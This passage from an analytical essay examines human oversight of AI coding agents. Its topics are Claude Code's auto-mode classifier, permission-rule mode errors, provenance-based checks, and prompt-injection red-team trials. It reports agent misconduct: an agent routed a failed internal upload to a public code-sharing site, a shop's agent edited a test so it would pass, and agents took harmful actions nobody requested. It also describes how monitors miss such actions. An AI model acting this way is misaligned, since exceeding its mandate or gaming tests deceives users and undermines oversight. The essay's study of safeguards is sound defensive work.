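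Mitchell and colleagues' remedies include asking users to record a view before they see the agent's, grouping related actions into one review, rotating staff and enforcing breaks. They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the overseer catches them, much as Anthropic did with its dangerous commands. Airlines test pilots on failures in simulators for a similar purpose. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the results against staff.

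### The case for lighter supervision

Anthropic drew a different conclusion from its experiment, and in August 2026 it began making "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans. In this mode, a classifier checks each action in place of the user and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89 percent).

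The overlap between the two checks is the strongest part of the case. The testers' reviews added almost nothing, because they refused only six commands that the classifier would have allowed. If both had checked every command, they would have stopped 943, or 89.6 percent.

Anthropic also examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged. In 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode, the agent took a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. Users chose their own mode, so the groups may have differed in other ways, and a language model graded the harm. All of this evidence comes from the company that sells the product. Yan's experiment gives some independent support. People who saw only the actions a model had referred to them blocked almost as many unrequested actions as people who saw every action, and the gap of about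 six points could easily be due to chance.

The classifier can catch a change of strategy when the new method is dangerous. At Anthropic, after an upload to an internal drive failed, the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked this and asked the user what to do. The classifier probably would not have stopped the shop's agent, because editing a test inside the project is neither destructive nor hard to undo.

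Lighter supervision therefore seems right for routine commands, where human approval adds little, but it does not address unannounced changes of method. It could let users give more attention to plans and to the few changes that affect the purpose of the work. Nobody has tested whether users do this, and some developers in the interview study skimmed summaries, which gives some reason for doubt.

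### Fewer settings

The argument for removing modes also applies to an agent's permission settings, but products have been adding modes. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced auto mode as an option between approving each action and skipping the checks entirely.

The new mode also changes what some existing settings do. Nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version have written standing rules that let some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules are very broad, such as those that allow any Python program. Auto mode sets these broad rules aside, but they apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode. Someone used to the classifier might switch to manual approval to be more careful and find that Python programs now run without any check. This is close to the conditions Norman described for mode errors.

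Auto mode can also end without a command. Claude Code returns to manual approval after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. This is an automatic transition in the aviation sense. It seems reasonable, because it brings the user back in when the agent is having difficulty, but an agent left running overnight will stop and wait.

Nobody can shorten the list of an agent's possible strategies in the same way, but developers can limit what the agent can do. For example, they can run it in a sandbox, which isolates its tools from the rest of the computer and the network. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. Restrictions limit the damage an agent can do, but they can also lead it to change strategy, as the missing connection did with the shop's agent.

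### Formal checks

The permission logic of a harness has a defined list of states and fixed rules, which formal checking requires. Model checking could show, for instance, whether Claude Code's broad standing rules come back into force when auto mode ends by itself. The language model has neither defined states nor fixed rules of this kind, so nobody can prove that an agent will keep to its strategy.

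A proof about the rules would also not cover the parts of the system that supply their inputs. Yan built a program that uses a language model to label each real tool by its consequences, such as spending or deleting, and then applies standing rules mechanically. In tests with "never" rules, the program failed to block 14 percent of the tools it should have blocked, because the model had labelled them wrongly. When Yan had the model label ten difficult tools ten times each, five received different action labels in different runs. The autothrottle at Amsterdam was similarly vulnerable to wrong inputs.

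Hossain and colleagues avoid this weakness in part by having an ordinary program record what the agent does and where each file came from. If the agent writes a new file $z'$ after reading $z_1, \dots, z_k$, the program assumes that the new file may contain something from all of them:

$$\mathcal{L}(z') \supseteq \mathcal{L}(z_1) \cup \dots \cup \mathcal{L}(z_k)$$

$\mathcal{L}$ is the set of sources behind a file. A file built from raw invoice data therefore stays labeled as raw invoice data, whatever the agent names it. Before an important action, the program compares these sources with the user's rules and returns "allowed", "violation" or "unknown". It can block an action that returns "violation" or "unknown" without asking anyone.

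In tests with two small open models, the program reduced the number of runs with unauthorized actions from 52 to 6 of 120 for one model and from 58 to 7 of 120 for the other, while each model completed four fewer harmless tasks out of 120. The program depends on a complete record of events. When parts of the record were missing, it blocked whatever it could not evaluate, and the share of harmless tasks completed fell to 76.7 percent. Hossain and colleagues say their definitions are not a formal guarantee. The approach suits rules about where data may go, but it would need a different rule to detect that a test had stopped testing anything.

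When behavior varies between runs, testers usually rely on repeated trials instead of proof. Trajectory Labs, a company working for Anthropic, tried 72 attacks on agents in auto mode, ten times each. The attacks hid instructions in material the agent would read, to make it abandon its user's task. None succeeded against the three Claude models tested. If all 720 trials on a model were independent, the attacks' true success rate could still be as high as about 0.4 percent. But repeats of one attack are not independent, and treating each attack as a single trial raises that limit to about 4 percent. Neither limit applies to attacks that nobody tried.

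### Matching responsibility to authority

Jalaeian and colleagues argue that people must be able to take full control of any automated system because they are responsible for what it produces. They add that being allowed to step in is not enough, because people with too much other work to monitor the automation will be held responsible for actions they could not have controlled.

Agent users are often in that position. Mitchell and colleagues point out that companies tell users to review and double-check an agent's work, but users have almost no effective way to do this. They recommend that whoever approves an agent's actions should not benefit from approving them. A large firm can arrange this, but the owner of the online shop wants the test to pass and is the only person who can ask how it passed.

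Consent can make the mismatch worse, as it could for pilots who approved changes they did not understand. A log of Yan's experiment would record that people approved 90 percent of the unrequested actions that went ahead under the standing rules. An employer or insurer could reasonably read this as proof that the user had decided. For volunteers who saw only a short description of each action, the log would record 66 approvals of unsafe requests, although the prompt had left out the facts that made them unsafe.

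Companies can bring responsibility and authority closer together in two ways. They can give users more effective authority, through prompts that state consequences, easy ways to undo an action, and the power to rule out an approach. They can also accept more of the responsibility for decisions their software makes. When auto mode allows an action that the user never sees, the engineers who built and tuned the classifier have made that decision, much as Boeing's engineers decided what an autothrottle in HOLD would do.

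Anthropic says that auto mode does not eliminate risk, and it still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This is sensible because a missed error there can be irreversible, but it also leaves users responsible for the kind of judgment that 86 percent of the testers got wrong.
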